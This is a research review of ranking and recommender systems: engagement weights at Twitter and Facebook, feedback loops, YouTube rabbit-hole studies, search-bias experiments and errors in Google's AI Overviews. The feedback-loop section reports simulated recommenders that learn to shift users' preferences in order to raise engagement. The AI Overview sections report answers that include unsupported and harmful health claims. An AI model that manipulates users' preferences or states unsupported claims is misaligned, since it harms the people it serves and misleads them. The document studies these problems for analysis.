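Overall, participants rated the ranked tweets as slightly more welcome than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own A/B tests, which had found that ranking made people spend more time on the service. Ranking therefore increased the time people spent on Twitter even though they liked its selection of political tweets less.

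The comparison covers Twitter's whole system, including how it found posts by strangers, so it cannot isolate the effect of the reply weight. The sample was younger and more Democratic than the US Twitter users in a national survey. Participants had to consider every tweet, when normally they could have scrolled past some. The study recorded their feelings immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the hostility lasted.

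### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook tried to choose a better proxy for what users value. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passively consumed videos and articles. The company cited research suggesting that contact with other people is better for well-being than passive scrolling. According to internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee, staff also hoped to reverse a decline in comments, likes and reshares during 2017.

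The Wall Street Journal reported on these documents in September 2021. Under the new formula, a like earned a post one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. A long comment takes more effort than a like and is a plausible sign of a meaningful exchange, but people also write long comments when they quarrel. Facebook's researchers warned in internal memos that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were unusually common among reshares. European political parties complained to Facebook that the change rewarded attacks. One Polish party estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%.

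A month later, the Washington Post published its own analysis of how Facebook's weights had developed. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* recounts that the Post examined internal documents and interviewed employees. The Post reported that from 2017 Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had confirmed that posts attracting many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero. According to the documents, users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before.

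Facebook told the Journal that a change in ranking was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. It told the Post that it was working to reduce the distribution of content that creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions. The first reply addresses a broader claim than the memos made. They were about the kinds of post that the formula favoured. However, the memos are a selection of documents, and a political party's estimate of how its own posts changed is weak evidence of what caused the change. The result of removing the angry face from the formula is stronger evidence, because it followed from changing a single weight.

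### How much engagement reveals about value

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that how well engagement reflects what people want depends on the kind of engagement. This qualifies the defence of engagement ranking that people usually click on things because they want them. In September and October 2024, the researchers collected the feeds of 715 US users of X and asked them how important basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, were to them. A language model identified the values that each post expressed. The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in their feed, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

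Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the posts that X's system promoted from among these had a correlation of −0.15. The correlation for promoted posts was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans. Likes and reposts matched users' values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies had almost no correlation with users' values (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), perhaps because people often reply to object.

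A like therefore seems to carry information about what someone values, but the 2023 formula gave it a small fraction of a reply's weight. The evidence on replies is thin, however. The researchers analysed 961 reactions from 149 people, and only about 65 of these were to replies if replies made up the same share as in engagement overall (6.8%). Epstein and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether these replies cause the mismatch. They also use the 2023 weights to explain feeds from 2024, and nobody outside X knows which weights it used then.

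Ranking posts by what users say they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each participant's 20 or so tweets by whether the participant wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, but when the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without it, most of this bias disappeared.

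The bias may depend on which groups are involved. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and others, in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Surveys also cover few users and posts, and people may give answers that they think reflect well on them or that describe who they would like to be, such as saying they want more science and less celebrity gossip.

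### Whether retention corrects the proxy

Companies also track retention, meaning whether users keep coming back over weeks or months. A feed that makes people miserable should eventually lose them, so a company that tests its ranking for retention has a reason to avoid making them miserable. For this reason, Milli and colleagues predicted that Twitter's ranking would leave readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad than the chronological timeline. Readers did feel happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also felt angrier, more anxious and sadder. This prediction was the only one of the study's five hypotheses that the data did not support.

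Retention is a slow and coarse signal in the two-preference model as well. Users return as long as a visit is worth even slightly more to them than the alternative, so the user whose benefit fell from 5 to 1 still returns. If the platform again makes its content slightly more moreish, that user quits altogether, although engagement had only risen until then. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". Real users differ, so a company would probably see departures increase gradually, and a long A/B test could detect the first of them. By then, the service would already have stopped being worth using for the people who left.

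Facebook's experience with the angry face suggests that measuring activity can also fail to reveal a problem at all. If people were equally active before and after the company removed the angry face's weight, their activity would not have shown that the weight was spreading misinformation.

Competition might still reward a company that served its users better. Vendrov and Nixon argue that nobody has built better-aligned recommenders, despite their potential value, because the research is difficult and risky, and a company that paid for it would share the benefits with everyone else. They expect large investments once someone demonstrates a practical and profitable system. In 2021 they added that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative", which would also help explain why companies had felt little pressure to change.

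Retention and competition can correct a recommender only if users are dissatisfied enough to leave. Someone who enjoys reading insults about the opposing political party may return every day, while the people harmed by that hostility may not use the service at all.

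## Feedback loops between the system and its users

A feedback loop occurs when a system shapes its users' behaviour and then learns from that behaviour. A ranking system records reactions only to the posts it chose to show, and it uses those reactions to choose what to show next. If someone returns every day to read insults about the opposing party, the records can look the same whether that person wanted the insults before joining the service or developed a taste for them there.

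In each loop, the system shows a person some items and records how the person reacts. The company retrains the model on these records and those of other users, and the system uses the new estimates to rank the next items. The system records no reactions to items it left out, so the records don't show whether the person would have preferred them.

Over many rounds of feedback, the system's estimates of users' tastes can become less accurate even when those tastes have not changed. The feedback loop can also change users' tastes, and it can change the supply of posts and videos as creators adapt to what the system promotes.

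### Estimates that drift while tastes stay the same

Suppose a feed covers two topics, cooking and football, and gives each a weight of 10 for a new user. It shows the topics in proportion to their weights, and every click adds 1 to the weight of the topic clicked. The user clicks on 50% of cooking posts and 40% of football posts, and these rates never change.

In the first 20 views, each topic appears about ten times. Cooking gets five clicks and football four, so the weights become 15 and 14, and cooking's share of the views rises to 52%. Cooking then has more chances to get clicks, which raise its share again. The table shows the result if each topic gets its expected number of clicks.

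| Views so far | Weight of cooking | Weight of football | Cooking's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 230 | 76 | 51 | 60% |
| 2,950 | 1,000 | 398 | 72% |
| 26,800 | 10,240 | 2,560 | 80% |
| 1.3 million | 590,000 | 65,600 | 90% |

Cooking's share keeps rising towards 100%, though more and more slowly. If the feed showed each topic in proportion to the user's click rates, cooking's share would be 56%.

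Even if the user clicks on half the posts in each topic, chance differences in early clicks determine which topic takes up more of the feed. This set-up is a standard probability model called a Pólya urn, and it implies that 37% of such users would end up with one topic making up more than 60% of their feed.

The error occurs because the weights count clicks without dividing them by views. Dividing would give the correct rates of 50% and 40%. A model that predicts the probability of a reaction to each post, as X's does, also avoids this mistake. But if the system always showed the topic with the higher estimate, football would disappear from the feed, and the system could not detect whether the user later came to prefer it.

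*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated the feedback loop for 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, every user chose one new item based on how much they expected to like it and how high the system had ranked it. The researchers compared four common recommendation methods with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on the users' true tastes. After ten start-up rounds, they retrained each system every round for 90 rounds, using all the behaviour so far.

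To measure how alike users had become, the researchers paired each user with the person the system rated most similar. They then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. With repeated retraining, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than ideal recommendations would have. When they trained the systems only once, the effect was mild and soon faded.

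The extra similarity brought no matching gain in how much users valued what they chose. Those who did worst relative to the ideal tended to have become most like the users they were paired with. People with unusual tastes may do badly because the system represents them by a few broad patterns that fit the majority better. However, the simulated users already knew on average 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it, so they could learn little from recommendations. A service that introduces people to music they have never heard of could do more good than this model allows.

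The loop also distorts the testing of new systems. If a company checks a new model against past behaviour, the test favours models that resemble the old one, because the old one influenced that behaviour. Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary trial that weighting the records of past behaviour differently could make users less alike and serve them better.

### Tastes that change in response to the feed

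In the cooking example, the user's interests never change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens if each recommendation also alters the user's interest. The paper represents interest in an item or category as a number. In its simulation, an interest of 0 means a 50% chance of a click and an interest of 2 means 88%. For many items, interest rises slightly after a click and falls slightly if the user ignores the item. Someone whose interest starts slightly above 0 therefore clicks more often than not, which tends to raise their interest further.

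The researchers call interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began, and prove two results about an item that the system keeps showing forever. The first applies if there is always a chance of a further rise above some level of interest, and of a further fall below it. Interest will then, with probability one, eventually exceed any given limit in one direction or the other, although it may come back. The second also requires that single changes have a maximum size and that, at both extremes, interest moves outwards on average by more than some fixed amount. Interest then goes to an extreme and stays there.

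The first theorem is weaker than it sounds because its conditions also fit a person whose interest almost always returns to normal. Given unlimited time, even a very unlikely run of increases will occur. The second theorem's conditions exclude people who tire of a topic after seeing too much of it. Experiments are needed to find out whether real users meet those conditions.

In the simulation, the system showed five items at a time for 5,000 steps, and the user's interests drifted faster when its predictions were more accurate. Drift was fastest when the system was given the items that would reinforce themselves most, and next fastest when it was given the user's exact current interests. Drift was slower under two standard learning methods, which sometimes try items whose appeal is uncertain, and slowest under random recommendation. Under every method except random recommendation, both the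 feed and the user's strongest interests narrowed to the five most self-reinforcing items.

Adding random choices usually slows the drift, but it can also speed up the drift by helping the system discover the most reinforcing items. Jiang and colleagues recommend a steady supply of new items, so that the system can limit how often it shows each one. That would help less if a user is interested in a whole topic, since a feed can show a thousand new posts about the same conspiracy theory.

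A feed can also change who uses it, even if no user's views change. Inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away, which makes such articles more popular in the system's data. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a system's data caused by the system's own behaviour. This includes changes in who uses a service and in what those users like.

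### Why a system can gain by changing its users

A system that maximises clicks over a long period may get more of them by changing users' preferences so that they click more than by catering to the preferences they already have. Suppose that a viewer clicks on half of all travel videos but only 30% of videos about a political feud. After being shown ten videos about the feud, the viewer clicks on 70% of later ones. Over 100 recommendations, travel videos would get 50 clicks. Videos about the feud would get 3 clicks from the first ten recommendations and 63 from the next 90, a total of 66.

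A system that optimises only for the next click would recommend travel, while one that optimises for total clicks would recommend the feud whenever it predicts more than 20 views. The instruction to maximise total clicks is enough to make the system change the viewer, because the change leads to more clicks.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, report that companies including YouTube and Meta have led work on training recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions earn the most reward over time. They used a simulation to test whether recommenders would shift users' preferences to increase engagement. The simulated users all started with similar preferences. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which allowed the system to earn more engagement. A system designed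 to increase short-term engagement moved users somewhat towards one such set of preferences, while a system designed to increase long-term engagement shifted them strongly towards it.

The researchers then added a penalty for changing users' preferences. The new objective counted how engaging the recommended items would be under three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, the ones the user began with, and the ones the user would have developed with random recommendations. The last set approximates what the user's tastes would have become without a recommender.

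| System | Engagement under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under preferences formed by random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system earned the most engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value by the users' original standards. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by 30%. The researchers trained the penalised system to maximise the last two measures, so it is unsurprising that it scores best on them. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, random recommendations also push interests to extremes, though more slowly, so they are not a neutral baseline.

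A company cannot observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from users' past choices and predict how they would change under a new recommender. Systems trained with this model showed the same pattern, and the penalised one again did far better on the three measures combined. But the researchers had built the simulation so that a system would benefit from changing its users, and they acknowledge that this will not be true in every real setting.

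Training a system to consider only the next click doesn't always remove the incentive to increase later rewards. Krueger and his co-authors tested this with a simple game in which one action earns half a point more now but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A model that ignores the future should always take the half-point, and with ordinary training it did. They then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that gave up the half-point did better in later rounds, so they often survived and were copied, even though each one still learned only from its current reward.

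A company that tests several rankings for months and keeps the one with the most engagement could end up with a ranking that changes users, even if every model inside it predicts only the next reaction.

The researchers also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article always increased interest in its topic. Across 20 trials, selection among copies produced more accurate predictions sooner, along with larger changes in users' interests and in who used the service. These effects appeared only in models with accuracy above 60%. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent them by rotating the copies between separate groups of users, so that no copy benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple game but not in the news recommender.

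These experiments show that the incentive exists in simulations, but they don't show that a deployed system has acted on it. Carroll and his co-authors wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". To demonstrate such influence in a deployed system, researchers would have to show that its recommendations changed what people want and that the system had learned to favour those recommendations because they had this effect. An experiment on users can establish the first, but establishing the second requires access to the system's training or objective.

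### How far a platform can steer users and creators

Researchers can measure how much a platform is able to change behaviour without knowing its motives. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

*P* = maximum over changes *f* of the average over participants *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*))]

Here *z*(*u*) describes a participant's behaviour now, *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*) describes it after the firm makes the change *f*, "dist" is a chosen measure of the distance between the two, and E is the expected value. Suppose a video service has two options. The first would change each viewer's daily time with political videos by one minute, up or down. The second would change it by 30 minutes for one viewer in ten and leave the rest unaffected, for an average change of 3 minutes. The firm's performative power is the larger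 average, 3 minutes. Because the formula uses distances, one viewer's increase does not cancel another's decrease.

The definition also limits what a firm can gain by steering people rather than predicting them. If *L* is the most that the firm's prediction loss can change for each unit of change in behaviour, then:

loss from learning on past data ≤ lowest loss possible with steering + 4*LP*

When *P* is close to zero, a firm can gain almost no accuracy by changing people's behaviour instead of only predicting it. The same distinction between changing and predicting behaviour applies to revenue or watch time.

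*Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which can alter the traffic they predict. For ranking systems, Hardt and his co-authors propose finding a lower bound for *P* by swapping the first two items and measuring how many clicks the top item loses. This method assumes that what one viewer sees does not affect another's choices. *An engine not a camera* (2024) reports a similar experiment on Google Search, where swapping the first result with the second or third significantly changed the clicks on them. The experiment shows that ranking influences which page people open, but it doesn't show that ranking changes their opinions or tastes.

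Participants can also be creators, who may alter the length, subject or description of their videos to rank higher. In the mathematical model of Hardt and colleagues, creators make such changes only if the cost is no more than they would gain from the platform's promotion over their best alternative. The platform's power over creators is greatest when it is a monopoly and can set different demands for each of them. With two interchangeable platforms, that power can fall to zero, because creators would leave whichever demanded more. But real platforms are not interchangeable for a creator with a million followers on one of them.

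This result is theoretical, but the political parties that complained to Facebook about its 2018 formula described this kind of adaptation. Once the supply of content has changed, even a chronological feed contains more of what the ranking rewarded. Chaney and her co-authors also note that Amazon and Netflix produce content based on data about their customers' behaviour.

### "Rabbit holes" on YouTube

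The best-known claim about these loops is that YouTube leads people down a "rabbit hole", from ordinary videos to increasingly extreme ones. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier kinds of research with different results. Audits, in which automated accounts or people followed fixed rules such as always clicking on the top recommendation, found that the recommendations were politically slanted. Panel studies followed real users for months and found that, on average, their viewing of radical videos did not increase over time or during long sessions, and closely matched what they looked at on other sites.

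Neither method isolates the recommender's effect. Panel data show what people watched, but not what YouTube recommended or what they would have watched without those recommendations. Accounts that click by rule have no preferences to compare the recommendations with.

Hosseinmardi and his co-authors combined real viewing histories with bots. From a panel of 87,988 US desktop users between October 2021 and December 2022, they selected 125 histories, 93 from people who watched far-right news and 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news. For each history, four logged-in bots first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube would learn the same preferences for all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three followed only recommendations: one chose the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from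 the homepage. Including repetitions, there were 1,304 runs.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less-partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person. The gap was small for centrist viewers and larger for people who watched more far-right content. Homepage recommendations were the most moderate. The gap stayed about the same over the 60 videos, so the runs showed no gradual shift towards extreme content.

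The researchers also examined people who had just watched several far-right videos in quick succession. Earlier work had found that such bursts predict more partisan viewing afterwards. The gap between the real person and the recommendations widened after a burst, which suggests that the person's interests had changed rather than that the recommender had overreacted.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to centrist videos. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, whether the bot had previously watched 30 or 120 videos from that history. The homepage adjusted more slowly, particularly after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. A person trying to leave a topic behind would still see some of it when they opened the site.

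Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewers' preferences mostly determine what they watch. Their method attributes the whole difference between the real person's viewing and the bots' viewing to preference. But the real person may have been picking the most partisan of the recommended videos, in which case the recommendations and the person's choice both contributed. The method tests whether the recommender pushes people beyond their present tastes, but it cannot determine where those tastes came from, since someone in the panel may have used YouTube for years before the first of the 60 training videos.

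The study also has practical limits. It covers only desktop viewing, gives every video on a channel the same political score, and compresses months of activity into two or three days.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants to test whether recommendations change people's opinions. The researchers built a video site that resembled YouTube and gave some participants more partisan recommendations than others. Participants chose what to watch, for an average of 23 minutes according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and then answered questions about their political views. The more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect.

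This is strong evidence against large effects from a single session, since the sample was probably big enough to detect them. It is weaker evidence about years of daily use, in which shifts too small to detect after 23 minutes might add up or might fade overnight. An average can also hide strong reactions in a few people, and some users are harmed in ways that don't involve opinions, as when a feed keeps showing them self-harm content (see "Severe harm to a vulnerable minority"). Other changes leave a record that continues to affect the feed, such as the lasting changes in whom X users follow (see "Effects on political opinion and on violence").

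For recent YouTube users, then, existing preferences explain most of the extreme viewing that critics had attributed to the recommender. This may not have been true earlier. In 2019, YouTube changed its recommendations and claimed that this had cut the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50–70%. If that figure is right, the earlier recommendations caused much of that viewing. Researchers cannot test this directly because the old system no longer exists.

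## Errors in search results and machine-written answers

People use search engines to find out what is true, so a bad result can leave them with a false belief. A list of links at least lets them compare several pages. Google's AI Overview puts a single answer above that list, and many people don't read past it.

### Why people trust the top result

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that users look at as few as the first three to five search results. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a paper from psychologist Robert Epstein's research group, explains people's trust in top results as a learned habit. Most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the right answer comes first almost every time. People therefore learn to trust the top result, and they keep trusting it when a question has no single right answer, such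 as which guitar brand is best.

The habit saves time and usually does no harm, but it means the order of results can influence people who have not yet made up their minds.

### Experiments with biased rankings

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) tested whether the order of search results can change how people vote. They ran five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants said which candidate they preferred, researched the candidates on a mock search engine, and then stated their preference again. Some saw results favouring one candidate at the top, others saw results favouring the opponent at the top, and a control group saw a mixture.

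The biased rankings shifted preferences by 20% or more, and by up to 80% in some demographic groups. The researchers could also disguise the bias so that participants showed no awareness of it. In one experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, the 8.6% who noticed the bias shifted further on average than the rest.

These percentages are easy to misread because they measure the increase in the number of people who choose the favoured side. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) describes a later experiment that gave 246 people biased results about artificial intelligence. Before searching, 124 of them held the opinion their results favoured, and afterwards 155 did. That is a 25% increase, but the share of participants holding the opinion rose by only 13 percentage points, from 50% to 63%. The number holding the favoured opinion rose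 by 30.9% in a second experiment, on fracking, and by 17.8% in a third, on whether people are born gay.

A shift of this size could still decide a close election. Suppose that 10% of voters are undecided, that 80% of these use the search engine, and that these users are evenly split between two candidates. Each candidate then has 4% of the electorate from this group. If biased results increase one candidate's support in the group by 20%, 0.8% of the electorate changes sides and the margin moves by 1.6 points. A candidate can answer an opponent's television advertisement with another advertisement, but Epstein and Li argue that nobody could counter biased search results, because one company handles about 92% of searches outside mainland China.

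The effect would probably be smaller in real elections. In the experiments by Epstein and Li, participants had up to 15 minutes with an unfamiliar search engine, which sorted all 30 results from one side of the argument to the other. The researchers excluded anyone with strong views and asked participants for their opinions again straight after searching. Voters in a real campaign also hear from friends, newspapers and the candidates for months. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) replicated the effect with 3,600 people in 39 countries, so the original result is unlikely to be a fluke. But a replication with the same kind of set-up cannot show how long the effect lasts or how it competes with other influences. These experiments also do not show that any search engine favours a candidate.

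Epstein's group also tested the effect of an answer box above biased results. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, votes shifted by 48.7% with the box and by 44.1% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. But people who saw the box clicked on about a fifth fewer results. A direct answer may therefore add little to the influence of an already biased ranking while making people less likely to look at other pages.

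### Searching to check the news

Media-literacy campaigns advise people to search online when they doubt a news story. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in the United States that tested this advice. Participants judged whether popular articles were true, and six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles.

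In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search before judging an article. This group was 5.7 percentage points more likely than the control group to rate a false or misleading article as true. In the second, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly rated a false article as false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true changed their answer to false.

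Belief in false articles also rose by 6.6 points when people searched three to six months after publication, and by 6.7 points for articles about COVID-19. In these experiments, the same people answered twice, so some may have changed their answers only because they were asked again. The last experiment avoided this problem by using a separate control group. The other participants had to search on Google, and belief in false articles rose by 10.7 points.

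In that last experiment, a browser extension also recorded which results people saw. Searches about false articles returned at least one unreliable news site 38% of the time, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief rose among people when at least a tenth of their links led to unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers did not randomly assign people to good or bad results, so other differences between the two groups may account for part of the difference in belief.

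Some people got poor results because of what they typed. About 9% of the queries were the article's exact headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". None of the searches that included "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those with both words did. Reliable outlets had not used the phrase, so low-quality sites filled the gap in the search results (see "Faults, operators' decisions and manipulation that reach everyone at once").

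Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 percentage points in the first experiment. The overall effect of searching therefore depends on how many of the articles are true. If 90 of 100 articles are true, the first experiment's figures imply about six more correct judgements (90 × 0.072 − 10 × 0.057 ≈ 5.9). If 50 are true, the gain is less than one. People probably search more often about stories they already doubt, which would make the benefit smaller than an estimate based on all news articles.

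*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports the opposite effect for false videos. After searching, 104 participants rated the videos' content as less credible, 1.9 instead of 2.2 on the study's index. This sample is much smaller than Aslett and colleagues' samples. The two results are compatible if searches about those videos returned better pages, since Aslett and colleagues found no harm where the results were good.

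### How an AI Overview is made and where it fails

Google's system first determines whether a query should get an overview. It then retrieves web pages, and a version of Google's language model Gemini writes a summary with links to its sources. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, because the model writes from retrieved documents and not only from what it learned in training. Google says overviews therefore generally do not "hallucinate", or state things without any basis, the way other language models might.

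Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, tested the system with 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all queries but 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Google also withholds some overviews after generating them. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, found 157 hidden in the code of results pages, which were less relevant to the query than the visible ones. Google does not publish its rules for deciding which overviews to withhold.

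Errors can enter at retrieval if a page is wrong, out of date or planted to mislead. Studies differ on whether overviews use better sources than ordinary results, partly because they compare overviews with different parts of the results list. Xu and colleagues found that the overviews' sources averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for the whole first page. But the top result alone scored 0.78, higher than the 0.74 for overviews on the same queries. The comparison with the top result matters more because people mostly read the top of the list. For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that the overviews' sources scored slightly lower than the top five results on four of six quality measures. The overviews cited more commercial sites, such as WebMD, and fewer government and academic ones.

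The model can also add or change information when it writes the summary. A parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview told her to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. Xu and colleagues split the overviews in their sample into 98,020 claims and compared them with the cited pages. They could not find 7.0% of the claims in the pages. The pages contradicted another 2.7% and disagreed with each other about 1.4%. The total of 11% may be too high because the researchers did not collect social media posts. If those posts supported every claim they could have, the share would fall to about 5%.

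Other tests have found much weaker support. The AI start-up Oumi found that the cited sources did not support a third of claims, and Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 43% of the cited statements they could check lacked support. Differences in method explain some of the gap. Xu and colleagues checked claims against whole pages and used mostly short queries. Oumi checked claims only against the passages Google's links pointed to, and Agnoli and colleagues asked long medical questions.

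A link may also have little to do with how the model produced a claim. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews with well-supported statements were no more accurate than others, and that those without sources scored as well as those with them. This may be because Gemini writes much of the answer from what it learned in training and finds matching links afterwards, though the study could not test that explanation. A claim can also be true without support from its link, or false because the linked page is wrong, so measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers.

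### Counting wrong answers

Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI compiled with their answers. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and repeated the test in February 2026, after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The share of correct overviews rose from 85% to 91%, according to Search Engine Land. But the share of correct answers that readers could not fully verify from the links rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder. Oumi counted an overview as correct if it answered the question, even if it also contained false details.

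The Times reported in April 2026 that Google provides tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, in a passage that beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* quotes. The calculation starts from Google's figure of more than 5 trillion searches a year:

5 trillion ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 571 million searches an hour

571 million × 0.09 ≈ 51 million wrong answers an hour

This total holds only if every search shows an overview and overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a figure of up to 225 billion a year, half of what the Times's method implies. This is consistent with assuming that half of all searches show an overview. Using Xu and colleagues' figure of 13.7% instead gives a much lower total.

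| Share of searches with an overview | Wrong answers per hour | Wrong answers per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million | 450 billion |
| 50% | 26 million | 225 billion |
| 13.7% | 7 million | 62 billion |

The lowest estimate is also uncertain, because half of the trending queries were about sport and people search for many other things. That estimate comes to about one wrong answer every two weeks for each of the 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews. None of these totals accounts for severity, so a wrong film release date counts as much as wrong advice to a cancer patient.

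Google said that the study had "serious holes". According to Oumi, a Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA does not resemble real searches and that some of its answers are wrong. Google prefers its own corrected version, which has about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other. This addresses the objection about wrong answers but not the one about real searches, because Google's version takes its questions from SimpleQA. Real searches may be easier than SimpleQA questions, or they may be vaguer and harder to answer correctly.

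Critics also questioned using one language model to judge another. Oumi checked a small sample by hand, including 25 accurate overviews, and used the errors it found to adjust its estimates. In its published account, Oumi names the judge as GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another. It also sells tools for building models like the one it used to check the sources, so it benefits from publicity about unreliable answers. Still, judging whether an answer matches a known fact is fairly simple, so the 91% is probably more reliable than the finding on how many claims lack support.

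### Wrong answers about health

In January 2026, the Guardian reported dangerous errors in Google's AI Overviews about health. One overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said that this was the opposite of standard advice and could increase patients' risk of dying, according to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). People with the disease often lose weight and need the calories to withstand treatment. *Google AI Overviews Flagged for Health Misinformation After Investigation Finds Medical Errors* lists other errors the Guardian found in overviews about liver blood tests, cancer screening for women and mental health.

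Google told the Guardian that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the overviews linked to reputable sources. It later removed the overviews for some searches about normal liver-test results, though the newspaper found that slightly reworded searches could still produce them. Journalists look for failures, so their examples show that dangerous answers occur but not how often.

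In April 2025, Hu and colleagues studied a larger sample of 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care. On 322 results pages, an overview appeared with a featured snippet, a box that quotes an answer from a single web page. The two were inconsistent on about a third of these pages. Most of the inconsistencies involved different numbers, such as how long baby acne lasts, and only 1.8% of the pairs flatly contradicted each other. An inconsistency shows that at least one answer is wrong or incomplete, but not which one. Only 11% of the overviews suggested consulting a medical professional, though the researchers acknowledge that no agreed standard exists for when an answer should do so.

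In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 health questions into Google. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which physicians listed what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. Google showed an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness, and lost points mostly for omissions.

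For 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim. One error on the physicians' lists was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overviews did better in emergencies, telling people to seek care with appropriate urgency in all but about 21 of 413 cases (94.9%).

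The 22.2% covers only questions where physicians had anticipated a particular mistake, so it is not an error rate for all health searches. The questions were also written for chatbots and averaged 44 words, far longer than a typical search, but the main findings held for shorter questions. GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and on a sample of 3,000 examples it agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another.

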